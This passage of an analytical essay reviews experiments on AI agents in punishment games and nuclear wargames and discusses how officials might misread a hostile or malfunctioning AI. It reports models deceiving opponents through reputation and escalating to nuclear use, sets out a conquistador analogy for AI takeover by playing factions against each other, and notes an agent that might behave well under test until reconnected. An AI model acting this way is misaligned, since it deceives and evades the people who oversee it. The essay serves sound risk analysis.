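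Part of the gap between agents and people arises because human contributions fall steadily without punishment, so punishment can help by preventing that decline. The agents' contributions mostly stayed level or rose without it. One Qwen model was already contributing 15.6 of its 20 tokens in the last round, which left little room for improvement. But the largest Qwen model contributed only 8.0 without punishment and 7.5 with it, so lack of room can't explain every result. Teo also warns that the software recorded a zero for any punishment decision it couldn't read, and that the agents' choice of whom to punish changed with the wording.

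Qwen 2.5 is also small and old by the standards of late 2026, and other models do retaliate. In an earlier prisoner's dilemma tournament with nearly 32,000 decisions, Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros found that Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that betrayed it.

Some models punish strangers much more readily than people do. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 AI agents, based on four models, with 1,159 adults. Each participant watched one player divide 30 points with another. The participant could then give up as many as nine of their own ten points to wipe out the divider's earnings.

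People punished more as the split became more unfair and less as punishment became more expensive. The models behaved more as if they were applying a rule. They punished far more often once the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14, but further unfairness made little difference. Cost also influenced them less, and GPT-3.5, the oldest of the four, even punished more when punishment was more expensive.

Liu and colleagues also asked participants to rate how pleasant or unpleasant they felt. In an analysis of what best predicted punishment, this rating accounted for 21% of the total for humans, compared with 43% for o3-mini and 41% for DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason step by step. Asking about emotion made both people and models punish more. The ratings helped predict what the models would do, but they don't show that the models felt anything, because a model can produce the number an angry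 person would give.

These results make it risky to assume that an AI will weigh punishment as people do. A government might impose a penalty on an AI agent and see no change in its behaviour. An AI guarding a bank's network might respond to a trivial intrusion as harshly as to a serious one, however much that harmed the bank. The experiments involved points and tokens, so they don't show how likely either case is.

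### Threats and reputation

In Payne's nuclear games, models used threats and reputations much more skilfully than Qwen used tokens. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games over 329 turns. On each turn, both sides declared an intended action and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the declaration. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, or 95%. That figure is a share of games, not of the models' individual decisions. Claude used these weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum.

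Opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear threat or strike, and only 18% of the time after actual nuclear use. Eight of the available actions were concessions, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position.

The models used reputation to deceive. Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but when they were higher it went further than announced in at least 60% of its moves. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that it lost all of them. It won 75% of games with a deadline, partly because its opponents had stopped taking its threats seriously. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's record of not following through just before GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear attack.

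Officials could be misled if they predict an AI's behavior from its past conduct, as they might with a human enemy. An AI that has long shown restraint may do so only under the conditions it has faced so far. Human enemies also change under pressure, but officials know from experience what kinds of pressure to look for.

The rules encouraged some of this aggression, because territory went to whichever side escalated further and a model that surrendered lost the game. The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may also have contributed to GPT-5.2's change in behavior. Payne also told the models that one of the leaders was unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures, which probably encouraged some of the bluster. But the three models behaved differently from one another whichever leader they played, so that description can't fully explain their behavior.

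### Why the experiments disagree

Other researchers have found much more restraint. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to multiple-choice questions on nuclear policy. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers to the questions about crises.

The two figures measure different things. Payne counted games, each with about 31 decisions, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. If a model had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons at each decision, independently of the others, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

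1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47

Nearly half the games would include nuclear use even if the models were as restrained as those that answered the multiple-choice questions. In fact, 95% of the games did, so the different ways of counting explain only part of the gap.

An AI's behavior also depends heavily on its situation, as results for one model, GPT-5.2, show. In one study, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models, including GPT-5.2, to advise a nuclear-armed country at war with a country that could not retaliate. The instructions stressed winning and didn't mention civilians or ethics.

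| Experiment | What GPT-5.2 faced | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | A long crisis against another model | In 17% of its games |
| Payne, deadline | A crisis that ended on a fixed turn | In all of its games |
| Touchent | One final move against a defenceless country | In 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | A multiple-choice question, with no opponent | In fewer than 2% of answers |

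Small changes to the instructions can matter as much as the choice of game. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of Touchent's English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Adding an order to write out all its analysis in English raised the English rate to 93%. An aide's phrasing of a question might also sway a human general, but an order to think in English would be unlikely to. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) also found that models playing the prisoner's dilemma often reversed their behaviour when the language changed from English to Vietnamese.

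A model's behaviour also depends on the role it is given. Jensen and colleagues found that models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. ChatGPT never made a nuclear threat when it played Russia in the George Mason wargame, but its instructions penalised escalation. Russia specialists thought it was more logical and measured than the real Kremlin.

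The same model can give different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the crisis questions. The RAND players hoped to capture a copy of a rogue AI and learn from it. Investigators could run such a copy thousands of times to see what it tends to do, which they can never do with a human enemy. But because its answers could vary, they could not be sure what the copies still at large would do next.

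In most of these experiments, the researchers asked the models to play people or governments, so the results mainly show how AI systems imitate human conflict. An agent that escaped while trying to finish a task would not have been given such a role, and might resemble a human enemy even less.

### What models learn from people

The best argument for using human precedents is that language models learn from human writing, including histories of war, books on strategy and many stories about revenge. An AI system facing an enemy may well draw on the same ideas as a human officer. When Jensen and colleagues examined a sample of models' answers about China, a quarter mentioned China's policy of never using nuclear weapons first. In Payne's study, Claude built up trust over small matters and broke it over large ones, as human swindlers do. An official who had studied swindlers would have been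 better prepared for this than the other models were.

The closest comparison with human experts also found a good deal of overlap. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave 48 teams, made up of 214 national security experts, a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. They had three OpenAI models simulate similar teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

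But the simulated teams lacked the variety of real ones. Lamparth and colleagues told the models that some players were pacifists and others aggressive sociopaths, but this did not significantly change what the teams did. The simulated players also hardly argued. An official who used such a model to simulate an enemy's cabinet would miss the arguments that often decide what a cabinet does.

Other comparisons give inconsistent results on how AI models differ from people. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), an earlier paper by Teo, reviews 15 studies. Models cooperated more than people in some studies, coordinated worse in others, and came closer to the mathematically ideal strategy in still others. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), a version of Qwen cooperated in all 100 rounds and earned 300 units. People averaged 212 against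 a fixed partner, and another model, Phi, earned 177.

It is also unclear whether better models become more like people. The newer models in Lamparth's study matched the experts on fewer actions than GPT-3.5 did, but Liu and colleagues found that the reasoning models came closer than the others to how people weigh the cost of punishment. Human precedents are a reasonable source of ideas about what an AI might try, including tricks that officials would otherwise overlook. They are a much weaker guide to its goals or what would make it stop, which also depend on its developer's later training and its current task.

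### The conquest of the Americas

Some people look to history to judge whether a hostile AI could win. In the best-known example, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes three small European forces that defeated much larger powers. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later the Aztec capital fell. Francisco Pizarro set out to conquer the Inca empire with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Europeans, seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

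Kokotajlo argues that the conquistadors had better weapons than their opponents, but not overwhelmingly better ones. They also had more experience of conquest and were good at exploiting local quarrels. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and at least 80,000 local allies. If this comparison holds, an AI would not need miraculous technology to take over. It could advise one human faction against another and end up in charge of both.

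The obvious objection is that disease helped the conquerors. Smallpox killed many Aztecs, including soldiers and commanders, before the final siege, and the Inca empire was suffering from plague and civil war when Pizarro arrived. After readers raised this point, Kokotajlo conceded that such conquests might need a period of chaos. He withdrew the concession after reading three long history books, and in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion had not changed.

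Afonso's campaigns are the best reply to the objection, since neither plague nor civil war helped him. But he took ports rather than empires, had more support from home, and failed to capture Aden in 1513. Other expeditions ended in disaster. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, and only four survived the journey to Mexico. Kokotajlo presents the cases as suggestive rather than proof, which seems right. They make it harder to claim that a small force can never defeat a large one, but they don't show how often it happens.

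The comparison between an AI and the conquistadors is also about power, not motives. Cortés wanted land, gold and a pardon for an illegal expedition, and the Aztecs could have worked out at least the first two. An AI might want none of these. The defenders' behaviour may be the most useful part of this history for people facing an AI. The Inca emperor let Pizarro approach because Pizarro had promised to come in peace, and many of the Aztecs' neighbours thought the Spaniards were a smaller threat than the Aztecs. Governments that distrust one another could make a similar mistake with an AI that offered each of them help against the others.

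### Two ways to misread an AI

People who treat a malfunction as an enemy may do more damage than the malfunction. They could attack a country that had nothing to do with it, or disconnect thousands of harmless systems. They could also waste days trying to deter or negotiate with a program that is only following a badly written instruction. The instruction would remain uncorrected, and the next agent to receive it might do the same thing.

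Payne's games include an example of how this could start. When the accident rule made a side's action more extreme, only that side knew it was an accident. In one game GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign against military targets, and the rule turned it into all-out nuclear war. An opponent who saw only the result would have had good reason to think GPT-5.2 had meant to destroy its country.

Treating an adversary as a malfunction is also dangerous, because engineers would patch the system and switch it back on. That would give it another chance and might show it what they had noticed. They might also discuss their next step on a network that the system could read. OpenAI made a mild version of this mistake when it quickly restarted its security tests in July, although its agents weren't malicious.

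Which mistake is worse depends on the response officials are considering. Suppose that leaving an adversary connected would do 50 times as much harm as disconnecting a harmless system. By the same reasoning as in the RAND players' dilemma over China, officials should disconnect the system if they think there is more than a 2% chance (1 in 51) that it is an adversary. Now suppose that a mistaken missile strike would do ten times as much harm as wrongly holding back. Officials should then be at least 91% sure (10 in 11) before they strike. An official who puts the chance at 10% should therefore disconnect the system but not launch a missile strike.

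Investigators can sometimes narrow down the cause by experiment. After the invented blackout, engineers could run a copy of the agent on a simulated grid and stop rewarding it for a low number of fault reports. If it no longer switched off substations, the reward was probably the cause. If it still did, they would have to look for another cause, such as a hidden instruction or an aim nobody had given it. A capable adversary might recognise the simulation and behave well until it was back on the real grid, so a good result would not be enough to justify reconnecting it.
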